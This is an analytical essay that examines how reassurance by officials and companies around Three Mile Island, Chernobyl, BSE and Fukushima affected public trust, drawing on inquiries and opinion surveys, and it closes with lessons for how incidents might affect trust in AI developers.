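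In the mid-1960s, the AEC's own safety advisers concluded that a core meltdown in one of the new, larger reactors could release radioactivity outside the containment. The AEC had to admit that a disaster was possible, though unlikely. Critics publicized the possibility that containment could fail and, by Wellock's account, public trust declined.

The AEC had known about the danger in general terms for years. WASH-740, a study it published in 1957, estimated that the worst accident at a reactor near a large city could kill 3,400 people. The AEC's reassurance at first relied on an optimistic reading of this published evidence. But when an update for larger reactors in 1964 and 1965 produced far worse figures, the AEC concealed them until opponents threatened legal action in 1973.

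Trust fell here after an admission rather than an accident. Because the admission followed a decade of reassurance, people may have reacted more to the contradiction than to the risk, so the case may be weaker evidence against candor than it seems. An agency that had stated the risk from the start would have had nothing to retract, though it might also have won permission for fewer reactors.

The AEC next used statistics to tell people that nuclear power was much less risky than air travel and other things they accepted. The public did not respond well, and critics found serious problems in the method behind the figures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the main study's summary, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

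### Three Mile Island

The best evidence on what people said during the accident comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), which reported in October 1979. It found that before the accident, the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), had consistently asserted that the plant was safe overall. Met Ed had also described the new reactor's difficulties in weekly press releases, but local journalists did not follow up on them and often did not understand them.

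Met Ed had published some of the bad news but got no credit for it. The same could happen to AI developers that describe their models' failures in long technical documents, since people can't remember a candid message they never saw.

On the first morning, March 28, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relying on the company, told reporters that everything was under control. By late afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had led him to believe. Some instruments in the core had shown temperatures above 2,000°F that morning, and engineers had dismissed the readings as faulty.

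Investigators disagreed about whether Met Ed had lied. In 1981, NRC investigators concluded that the company had not intentionally withheld information from the state. The staff of a House committee examined the same day and concluded that managers had made the accident sound less severe than they believed it was.

According to the Kemeny Commission, Met Ed lost its credibility with state and local officials and the news media through its handling of information in the first three days, partly because it was slow to confirm pessimistic news. On the third day the governor and the White House agreed that Harold Denton of the NRC would speak about the state of the plant, the governor's office about evacuation, and the White House about federal relief. The plan gave Met Ed no specific role in informing the public.

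The commission dates Met Ed's loss of credibility to the first days of the accident and does not trace it to the years of safety claims beforehand. Its finding is good evidence against reassuring people in the middle of a crisis, but it doesn't show that Met Ed would have kept its credibility if it had been more candid in 1978. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, decided not to comment even when its officials thought others were misinforming the public. The commission did not measure how that decision affected the company's reputation.

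The commission analyzed the sources that journalists quoted on the status of the accident and counted more reassuring statements than alarming ones, so a shortage of reassurance does not explain the public's fear either. The most frightening story of the week, the hydrogen bubble, came from the NRC. Some of its staff believed that the bubble inside the reactor might explode, while others argued, correctly, that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. Walker's *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, calls it the most important single event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

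More broadly, the Kemeny Commission criticized the effect of reassurance on the people giving it. It thought that years without harm to the public had turned a belief in reactor safety into a conviction, so that the industry and its regulators neglected warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send reactor operators clearer instructions. The company had not done so when a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island. Neither Met Ed nor the NRC had a specific plan for informing the public about an accident.

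Wellock says that after 1979 the American nuclear industry largely stopped claiming it was safe and tried to earn trust through compliance and reliable operation. He points out that airlines recovered public trust only through long stretches without a major accident.

### Chernobyl and the British hills

The Soviet authorities had also advertised the safety of their reactors before one exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. That February, *Soviet Life*, a magazine the government published for American readers, quoted Ukraine's minister of power, Vitali Sklyarov, as putting the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years.

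Some Soviet specialists knew of a serious reactor flaw before the Chernobyl accident. Tests at a sister plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. In *INSAG-7* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers criticized the failure to fix the flaw or explain its importance to operators. In 1986, the same group had relied on Soviet officials' account and put most of the blame on the operators. An inquiry that depends on the organization under investigation can repeat that organization's reassurances.

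After the explosion, the authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the neighboring city of Pripyat. They told the wider public nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout, and then issued a statement of a few sentences on the evening of April 28. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until May 14. The authorities deliberately concealed the accident, but in the first hours there was also confusion, because plant managers reported to Moscow that the reactor was intact.

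Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. As a participant he knew more about this than most people, but he also had reasons to prefer that explanation. The accident, the secrecy and his own policy of openness all affected trust in the same few years, so nobody can confidently separate their effects.

Western governments also reassured people. In Britain, the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament in early May that the radioactive cloud posed no health risk in the country. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales where rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the hills. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the last restrictions did not end until 2012.

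The officials appear to have believed the forecast. It was based on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid peat of the hills, grass could still absorb the caesium, and sheep ate the grass. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed Cumbrian farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), found that the experts' certainty did much to damage the farmers' trust in them. The farmers knew that hill soils differed from valley soils and that forecasts about farming are often wrong. Experts who showed no doubt seemed to them either ignorant or under orders.

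Wynne's interviews come closer to measuring trust than most evidence from inquiries does, and they support the idea that a sincere but overconfident message can backfire. They also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of one message, because the farmers were already quite distrustful. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many suspected that the government was using Chernobyl to hide older contamination.

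### Beef and "mad cow disease"

In November 1986 British government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that became a bigger problem for the ministry that had managed the sheep restrictions. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led a public inquiry into how the government had handled it. *The BSE Inquiry*, published in 2000, contains the clearest finding in any of these cases that reassurance backfired.

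Officials restricted information about the disease for about the first six months. When Phillips published the findings, he said that "after this there was no concealment", but that there was a "failure to give the public a balanced picture about risk", The Independent reported. He cleared the government of lying.

The British government's reassurances about BSE, or mad cow disease, were based on advice from a committee chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. In February 1989 the committee judged the risk to humans remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990, after a cat died of a similar disease, the government's chief medical officer said that everyone could eat British beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old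 daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

From November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and other potentially infective parts of cattle from human food, and its claim that beef was safe depended on slaughterhouses removing them. Phillips found that the government had often reassured people without mentioning this condition. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that should have been clean.

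On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected humans. The human disease, a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain. The Phillips inquiry concluded that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that the public felt betrayed by the announcement and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

This case suggests that reassurance can backfire even when it isn't a lie. Most of the officials believed that beef was safe and had scientific advice saying so. They negligently left out part of that advice, partly because they feared that the public would panic if it heard all of it. As in the earlier probability example, the government would have lost less trust if it had quoted Southwood in full, because it would already have said that humans might be infected.

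Phillips also thought playing down the risk had weakened the precautions. People don't always follow a rule carefully when they hear that it is an extra safeguard against a danger that probably doesn't exist. If he was right, the reassurance made the harm both more likely and more damaging to trust, and comparing trust after the event would measure only part of the damage the reassurance did.

He recommended openness about uncertainty and argued that the public would respond rationally to it. He had good evidence that the alternative had failed. But he relied mostly on judgment for the claim that openness would have worked in 1990, when beef sales were falling and several countries were restricting British exports.

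### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. At least four major investigations followed, and several blamed a belief that such an accident could not happen. The government's panel found that the utilities and the government had been "bound by a myth of nuclear safety", according to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks* (2012). A private commission of journalists and scholars gave the idea its best-known name, "the absolute safety myth", and Benedict's *The myth of absolute safety* (2014) takes its title from that phrase.

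The parliamentary investigation of the Fukushima accident, NAIIC (2012), was the first independent commission the Japanese parliament had ever set up. It emphasized collusion more than belief. It concluded that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'" because those responsible had "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel*, 2012).

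NAIIC found that the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulators had earlier told the utilities that they did not need to plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, but the plant was prepared for only 5.7 meters. TEPCO treated the figure as hypothetical and gave it to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

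Many of the people involved seem to have believed that a severe accident would not happen, so not all of this was lying. But they had arranged their work so that little would challenge that belief. New safety measures were awkward for an organization that had promised safety, because they implied that the plant had not been safe before. TEPCO admitted in October 2012 that it had feared stronger measures against severe accidents would increase public anxiety and encourage lawsuits and the antinuclear movement.

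*Fukushima in review* (2012), by Yoichi Funabashi and Kay Kitazawa, two leaders of the private commission, describes an example from Niigata prefecture, where an earthquake had shut down a large nuclear plant in 2007. In 2010, the prefecture planned a drill for an earthquake and a nuclear accident together. The national regulator advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, and the prefecture practiced for heavy snow instead.

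M. V. Ramana, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, similarly argues in the National Academies proceedings that overconfidence in nuclear power generally can lead to poor designs, inadequate safety studies and lax practice. Ten years after the accident, a follow-up review by the private commission's successors included a section on the birth of a new "safety myth" (International House of Japan, *Conclusion*, 2026).

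#### The word "meltdown"

TEPCO's statements during the accident are easier to judge. The company spoke of "core damage" for two months and acknowledged the meltdowns only in May, although an official at the nuclear regulator had told reporters on March 12 that a core might be melting. His agency soon replaced him as spokesman.

TEPCO long maintained that it had no definition of "meltdown". In February 2016 it disclosed that its own manual defined the term as damage to more than 5% of a core, and that by March 14, 2011, it had estimated that 55% of one reactor's core was damaged. Outside lawyers hired by TEPCO reported in June 2016 that Masataka Shimizu, its president in 2011, had instructed an executive not to use the word at a press conference. Naomi Hirose, TEPCO's president in 2016, called this a cover-up. The lawyers inferred that the prime minister's office had asked for the instruction,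 which the politicians concerned denied.

The disclosure happened because Niigata, where TEPCO wanted to restart reactors, had kept asking why the company took so long to admit the meltdowns. The reassurance therefore hurt TEPCO twice, in 2011 and again in 2016, when the company needed a local government to believe it. Surveys taken soon after an accident miss the later harm.

### Sincere, negligent and false reassurance

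| Message | What the speaker knew | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout poses no risk to health (British ministers, 1986) | Forecasts based on the wrong kind of soil | Sincere, but overconfident |
| Everyone can eat beef safely (British officials, 1990) | Advisers thought the risk remote but warned that they could be wrong | Sincere about the risk, negligent about the doubts |
| The reactor is under control (Met Ed, 1979) | Alarming readings that engineers did not believe | Disputed |
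| Utilities need not plan for a long blackout (Japanese regulators, before 2011) | After 2006, that a tsunami could cause one | Negligent at best |
| "Core damage" (TEPCO, 2011) | Estimates far above its own threshold for a meltdown | Knowingly misleading |

People lost trust after every kind of message in the table, so sincerity does not seem to protect much against this. It may still affect how much trust is lost and for how long. British officials could at least point to the advice they had relied on, whereas TEPCO's later presidents had to defend a company that had hidden what it knew. No inquiry compared the two losses on a common scale.

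The categories also overlap inside one organization. An engineer may know of a danger, a manager may half-believe somebody has dealt with it, and a press officer may sincerely announce that all is well. Scranton gave roughly this kind of sincere reassurance on Met Ed's behalf at Three Mile Island. The public tends to treat the organization as a single speaker that knew everything its engineers knew.

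### How far the case histories can be trusted

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so their reports leave out most reassurances that turned out to be right. Suppose that 90 of 100 organizations reassure the public and 10 are candid, and that a tenth of each group has a disaster. If each disaster leads to an inquiry, nine of the ten inquiries will find that the organization had reassured the public. A reader of these reports could easily conclude that reassurance leads to disaster, even though both groups had disasters at the same rate.

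False alarms can also do harm, though they get less attention. In 1976 the US government warned of a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, some of those vaccinated developed a paralyzing illness, and the government stopped the program. The health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the affair, and their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticized the experts' overconfidence. A collection with more cases like this one would make warnings look less safe.

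Hindsight is another problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an episode ended find that outcome more predictable than people who read the same account without the ending. In 2008, TEPCO's 15.7-meter estimate was one of several calculations, and it relied on a disputed assumption about where large earthquakes could occur. It looks damning now because the wave that came was about that high. Internal papers reduce this bias because they show what people wrote at the time, but investigators still choose which papers to quote.

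The inquiries' conclusions also depend on what they set out to examine. The private Japanese commission carried out "a crisis investigation rather than an accident investigation", according to International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), and concentrated on governance and leadership. Investigators who look for failures of governance will probably find them. The private, government and parliamentary investigations had different members and purposes, but all blamed human failings before the tsunami, which somewhat reduces this concern.

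The most serious gap in this evidence on backfire is the lack of a comparison. Each of these organizations ended up less trusted, but we can't observe what would have happened if the British government had quoted Southwood's warning in full or if TEPCO had been candid. The closest natural comparison is West Germany in 1986, where several authorities responded to the Chernobyl fallout with more warnings than Britain did. The federal government's advisers recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of radioactive iodine per liter of milk, while the state of Hesse set its own at 20. Parents had to decide which to believe. Each authority could defend its figure as cautious, but the disagreement gave people a reason to doubt them all.

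## Surveys and industry records after nuclear accidents

An inquiry can establish that an organization gave false reassurance, but measuring how many people changed their minds after an accident requires having surveyed people beforehand. After the three big reactor accidents, most pollsters questioned a new sample of people each time, and they usually asked about support for nuclear power. Support is an imperfect measure of trust, since someone can stop believing a utility and still want its electricity.

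### Three Mile Island

American pollsters published more than forty surveys between April 1979 and January 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. The Harris poll was the most useful because it had asked for years whether people favored building more nuclear plants. Before the accident, supporters led opponents by 26 points, according to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*. The lead shrank to 1 point shortly afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. Support was lowest about seven months after the accident, when opponents outnumbered supporters in two polls in October and November, around the time the Kemeny Commission published its official explanation. By January 1980, supporters led again by 12 points.

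Views about safety hardly changed. In the week after the accident, 30% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. Some of the shift against nuclear power came before the accident. In the October poll, Harris found for the first time a clear majority of Americans, 56% to 35%, opposed to having a plant in their own community. CBS News and The New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same answer.

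People judged the plant's owner, Met Ed, more harshly than its regulator, the NRC. Majorities consistently accused Met Ed of concealing the danger, while 44% rated the NRC's performance positively and 41% negatively. That fits the idea that false reassurance reduces trust, but people may also have judged Met Ed more harshly because it owned the reactor that failed, and the surveys include no earlier rating of the company for comparison.

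The polls also contain some evidence that reassurance works. Resources compared twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, and found that the wording could shift opposition by 40 points. Between 67% and 75% of people approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. Even just after a partial meltdown, many people were willing to accept a promise of stricter rules, though agreeing in a poll required nothing of them.

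### Asking the same people again

The Dutch researcher Verplanken surveyed a group of citizens about nuclear energy two months before Chernobyl and again one, six and nineteen months after it (*Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, 1989). Their attitudes were more antinuclear after one month and had partly recovered by the sixth. By the end of 1987, they were more antinuclear than in any earlier survey.

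The group's other answers help explain the later drop. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant jumped after the accident and then kept climbing. They rated the benefits of nuclear power no lower at first, but came to doubt them over time. If the study had ended at six months, it would have looked as though the public was getting over the accident. The study had no comparison group untouched by the accident, so other events in those nineteen months may have contributed.

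Verplanken also found only a weak relationship between how much people said their attitudes had changed and how much they had actually changed. That casts doubt on any poll that asks people whether an accident changed their minds. In a Cambridge Reports poll after Three Mile Island, for example, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and an equal share said it had made no difference, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Both figures may reflect how people felt that week more than what they had thought before.

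The equivalent study for Fukushima, *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013), surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland by mail in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. Acceptance of nuclear power fell only moderately, and people who had been relatively favorable before the accident mostly remained so. People's earlier views also strongly influenced how they judged scenarios for the country's future energy supply. This is close to what the cushion theory predicts, although the goodwill was toward a technology, and the company that failed was on another continent.

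The Swiss results also provide a little evidence about trust. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) describes related work by Visschers and Siegrist, who found that trust strongly affected how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, both before the accident and just after it. The accident lowered acceptance of nuclear power but did not much change how people decided whether to accept it.

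### Residents near a Chinese reactor

A larger change appeared in Lianyungang, the city next to the Tianwan nuclear plant in eastern China. For *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) surveyed 300 people there in August 2008 and a different 368 in the weeks after Fukushima. Each measure below runs from 1 to 5. The last column divides the change by the typical spread of answers so the rows can be compared.

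| Measure | August 2008 | Spring 2011 | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 2.82 | 4.62 | +2.0 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 | –0.8 |
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 | –0.7 |
| Trust in government | 3.15 | 2.81 | –0.4 |
| Awareness of nuclear risks | 2.52 | 2.85 | +0.4 |

Trust in the Chinese government fell after Fukushima, though the government had no part in the accident, but it fell much less than perceived risk rose. People can apparently become much more afraid of a technology while thinking only somewhat worse of those in charge of it. If the same holds for AI, anyone who used the rise in fear after an incident to estimate the loss of trust in developers would overestimate it. However, the two samples were taken more than two and a half years apart, so some of the change may have had other causes.

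Acceptance fell most among people who lived within 20 kilometers of the plant. On general questions about nuclear power, many supporters became neutral and few became opponents. But Huang and colleagues found that opposition to building a plant in the respondents' own city rose by 41 percentage points. After an earlier Japanese accident, at Tokai, the share of supporters barely dropped, but many more people said they were opposed. Reporting only the fall in support, or only the rise in opposition, can therefore make the same accident's effect on public opinion look trivial or disastrous.

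### Why some countries reacted more than others

Chernobyl is the closest this history comes to an experiment, because different amounts of fallout reached countries with different governments. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared opposition to nuclear power in eleven countries just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition rose by about 30 points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia, by 12 in France and by 6 in the United States. After a year, almost half of the increase remained.

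Opposition tended to rise more in countries that received more radiation. Across the countries with suitable data, the correlation between the average dose and the immediate rise in opposition was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. A year later it was still 0.79. Hohenemser and Renn concluded that most citizens had formed a fairly accurate idea of the danger despite the confusion. This supports the view of the public as a reasonable listener, though the data come from a small number of countries.

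The number of undecided people mattered too. Research on Three Mile Island had suggested that undecided people who turn against nuclear power tend to stay opposed, while supporters who waver often come back if the accident doesn't affect them personally. Existing opponents become more certain. As this would predict, the immediate increases in opposition in Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30% of people had no opinion beforehand, were among the largest.

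France and the Netherlands offer a rough comparison of two official responses. Their people received almost the same average dose, 0.22 and 0.23 millisieverts. The Dutch authorities restricted milk and vegetables, among other measures, and estimated that they had averted 15% of the first year's dose. The French authorities did almost nothing, and Hohenemser and Renn think a plausible reason is that officials did not want to make people worry about nuclear plants. Opposition to nuclear power then rose by 12 points in France and 12 to 18 points in the Netherlands, according to figures from Renn quoted by Huang and colleagues.

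The French government's reassurances therefore did no visible damage to support for nuclear power, and may have protected it. But 63% of the French were convinced that their government was not telling the truth. A government or company can lose its own credibility while people continue to support the technology. This comparison of two countries is inconclusive, because there is no matching figure for Dutch distrust and France got about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Still, it is one of the few cases in the nuclear record where countries received similar radiation doses but different official messages.

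Distance and familiarity affected public reactions to the other accidents. Three Mile Island raised opposition to nuclear power considerably in Canada and Sweden but had little effect in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*. In France, opposition continued a decline that had started in 1977, even though 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic.

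After Fukushima, WIN-Gallup surveyed people in 47 countries. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) analyzed 23,331 responses from 41 of those countries in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51% before the accident to 46.5% after it. The drop ranged from 1 percentage point in Colombia to 19 in Iraq, and support did not fall in Spain.

Press freedom made no consistent difference to how far support fell. Support in China fell by 14 points, even though a government that controls the news can keep reassuring people without much contradiction. Latré and colleagues also found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan and in countries that were building new reactors. The first result disappeared when they left out Japan's neighbors, and the second when they left out China and Russia. An earlier analysis of the same poll had found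 that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. Results that change this easily are a poor basis for predicting how any particular country would respond.

A more basic weakness of the poll is that pollsters asked people after the accident what they had thought before it. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change, because the interviewers had just reminded people of the disaster. Verplanken's finding about self-reported change is another reason to treat the 4.5-point fall as approximate.

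### How long the effect lasted

Three years after Fukushima, opinion near Tianwan had partly recovered, according to a third survey reported in *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018). Acceptance, trust and the other attitudes had moved back toward their earlier levels, most of all in the groups that had reacted most strongly. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and had become less tolerant of serious incidents. By then China was building reactors rapidly again, and its citizens had little say in this.

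Swiss opinion recovered less, although it had also moved less. In a yearly survey, worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011 on a 10-point scale. Kristiansen and colleagues then measured general opinion on a scale from 1 (in favor) to 4 (against). The average was 2.9 in 2012 and 2013 and 2.8 in 2014.

The long American polling record shows how hard it is to attribute public opinion to any one accident. The sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote in Physics and Society (2001) that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that Chernobyl turned a vast majority firmly against nuclear power. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* draws on 26 years of Rosa's polling data but reports that Chernobyl had little effect. According to the article, opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe.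 Hohenemser and Renn report a 6-point rise in American opposition, which fits the IEEE Spectrum account better than Rosa's.

Gallup first found a majority of Americans opposed to nuclear energy in 2016, five years after Fukushima. Opposition rose from 43% to 54% in one year, as Common Dreams (2016) reported, and support among Republicans fell from 68% to 53%. This does not look like a delayed response to Fukushima. Americans were evenly split, 49% to 49%, when Gallup (2019) asked again just before the fortieth anniversary of Three Mile Island. In a survey by Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specializes in opinion about nuclear energy, 77% were in favor. The two pollsters' figures are not directly comparable, because question wording strongly affects the results, but nuclear power has recovered from any loss of popularity the accidents caused.

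### Houses, food and Yucca Mountain

If nuclear accidents stigmatized places and products, we would expect people to avoid them, but house buyers barely avoided the area around Three Mile Island. *Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island on Residential Property Values* (Gamble and Downing, 1981) examined every valid sale of a single-family house within 25 miles of the plant, and in two control areas, from four years before the accident to nine months after. Sales within 10 miles fell sharply, but the market returned to normal in about a month, and the study found no measurable lasting effect on prices. Buyers may have trusted the repairs, or may just have needed to live near their work.

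Food is easier to avoid. According to Renn, many people in Germany and Switzerland removed the top layer of soil from their gardens after Chernobyl, while others ignored official warnings and kept picking mushrooms. Several Western European governments banned vegetables from Eastern Europe but placed no controls on their own. After Fukushima, more than fifty countries and regions restricted Japanese food. The European Union lifted its last restrictions only in 2023, the same year China banned all Japanese seafood when TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea.

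Japanese shoppers regained confidence in food from Fukushima faster than foreign governments did. In surveys by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, the share who said they hesitated to buy it fell from about 19% in 2013 to about 6% ten years later. The stigma was not permanent, although a decade is a long time for farmers to wait for it to fade.

No accident had happened at Yucca Mountain, the proposed waste store where Slovic and other researchers had studied people's mental images. Congress chose it in 1987 as the only site to investigate, and most Nevadans opposed the store. In the early 1990s the nuclear industry paid for a large advertising campaign to convince them that the risks were small. James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz called the campaign a fiasco in *The Nevada Initiative* (1993). They thought it failed mainly because Nevadans did not trust the people behind it, and that the publication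 of its private plans for managing opinion made matters worse.

The government dropped the project in 2010, so nobody found out whether a waste store would have driven away tourists. There is some reason to doubt it, since visitors came to watch when the government exploded atomic bombs above ground about 65 miles from Las Vegas in the 1950s. The campaign's failure is better evidence about reassurance than about stigma. It suggests that a reassuring message may not produce even a temporary gain where people distrust the speaker from the start.

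### Did Three Mile Island end American reactor building?

The Just Security argument about AI depends on the claim that an accident stopped the growth of nuclear power. Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* gives the usual account, in which utilities canceled dozens of reactor orders after 1979, new rules sharply raised the cost of unfinished plants, and new construction stopped for most of three decades.

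The timing does not fit very well with the idea that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was the main cause of reactor cancellations. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, and later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculate in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that about 40% of all canceled reactors were canceled before 1979. They repeat the figure in a 2013 article, *Three Mile Island*.

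Their main explanation is that the electricity wasn't needed. Demand had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 to the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. After the oil shocks, it slowed to about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates then climbed to around 20%, which was ruinous for plants that took years to build and earned nothing until they opened. A 1978 law also let independent companies compete to supply power, so investors rather than captive customers had to bear the risk of overruns. Costs rose in France, Germany and Britain too, without a comparable accident.

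Cancellation dates alone can't prove the case. About 60% of the cancellations came in 1979 or later, and knowing that a utility ordered a reactor long before the accident doesn't explain why it cancelled the order afterwards. Koomey accepts that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction. Reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 took unusually long to finish, perhaps because the rules changed partway through construction. But utilities had so much spare capacity that probably few, if any, would have ordered new reactors in the early 1980s. The accident probably made an existing decline steeper and longer.

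Koomey and Hultman include lost credibility among their five causes, and their explanation comes close to stating the backfire theory. They write that Three Mile Island made the public think twice largely because the industry "had assured us that such an accident couldn’t happen here". They do not measure this effect, and they list it alongside a 1975 reactor fire, the defection of three General Electric engineers to the antinuclear movement, and a construction blunder at a California plant.

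The evidence that an accident was the turning point is stronger for Chernobyl. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) find that the growth of nuclear plants worldwide declined immediately after 1986 and did not recover, mainly because of a slowdown in democracies. They argue that companies and unions with fossil fuel interests used public fear. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies increased after the accident, and only then were they associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, but not to speak about other safety issues.

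These results are preliminary, and the American part of the slowdown has a simpler explanation. Reactors that opened in the mid-1980s had been ordered a decade or more earlier, so openings would have nearly stopped soon afterwards even without the Chernobyl accident. The evidence on lobbying is more persuasive. Lobbying helped turn fear into policy, and some of those who used that fear had their own reasons to want fewer reactors.

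### What regulators changed

After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. It required better control rooms, more operator training and emergency plans covering roughly 10 miles around each plant. It also expanded its resident inspector program so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant. These measures clearly show that the regulator trusted the industry less. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in the year of the accident. According to *Nuclear reactions*, a review of the opinion research, public trust in the industry was at an all-time low, and this distrust counterbalanced the industry's demands for looser rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the stricter regime lasted until the 1990s, when a Republican Congress began to attack it.

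Chernobyl led governments to adopt, within five months, a convention that requires them to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with one outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Germany shut eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023, and Belgium and Switzerland also decided to phase theirs out. China suspended approvals for new plants but later resumed them.

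The size of these responses did not match the shifts in public opinion. Swiss opinion moved only moderately, yet the government gave up plans for new reactors three months after voters in the canton of Bern had narrowly backed building one. Opinion around Tianwan moved much more, but China continued its nuclear program after a pause. An AI developer should therefore not rely on polls alone to predict how an incident would affect it, because elections, existing parties and the strength of its opponents can matter as much as public opinion.

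### What carries over to AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern public reaction to accidents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, privately controlled, hard to detect and fast-changing, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the differences show which lessons don't apply to AI.

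Physical harm is one of those differences. Opposition after Chernobyl roughly followed the radiation dose, which people could learn because scientists measured it and journalists reported it, mostly accurately. An AI incident has no equivalent measurement. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records, patients may not know for months whether theirs were among them, and investigators may depend on the developer's own logs. People would have to rely on the developer's word more than the Dutch or the Finns relied on a power company's, so the developer's earlier honesty could matter more. An incident that cut off electricity or water would be harder to dispute, and the evidence from 1986 suggests it would also change more minds.

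People also use AI directly, which was never true of reactors. In the Swiss surveys, the strongest predictor of opinion was whether people thought the benefits of nuclear energy justified its risks. Someone who uses a chatbot every day experiences its benefits firsthand, and may keep using it after losing faith in the company, much as the French kept accepting reactors. But Met Ed's customers couldn't switch to another utility, while a chatbot subscriber can cancel in a minute, so any stigma from AI incidents should show up quickly in sales.

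Competition between developers makes the outcome harder to predict. Germany closed its reactors because of a nuclear accident in Japan, whereas many Americans seem to have regarded Chernobyl as a Soviet problem. After an incident at one AI company, its rivals will have a strong incentive to say that their systems are different. The public may not believe them, because the leading products look alike and the companies describe the dangers in similar terms.

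AI starts with less goodwill than nuclear power had, so more people would already be opposed when an incident happened. If they only become more certain, as opponents of nuclear power did, a standard poll question won't show the change. Polls about AI could therefore stay almost level after a serious incident, even if people who already distrusted developers became more willing to vote or campaign on the issue.

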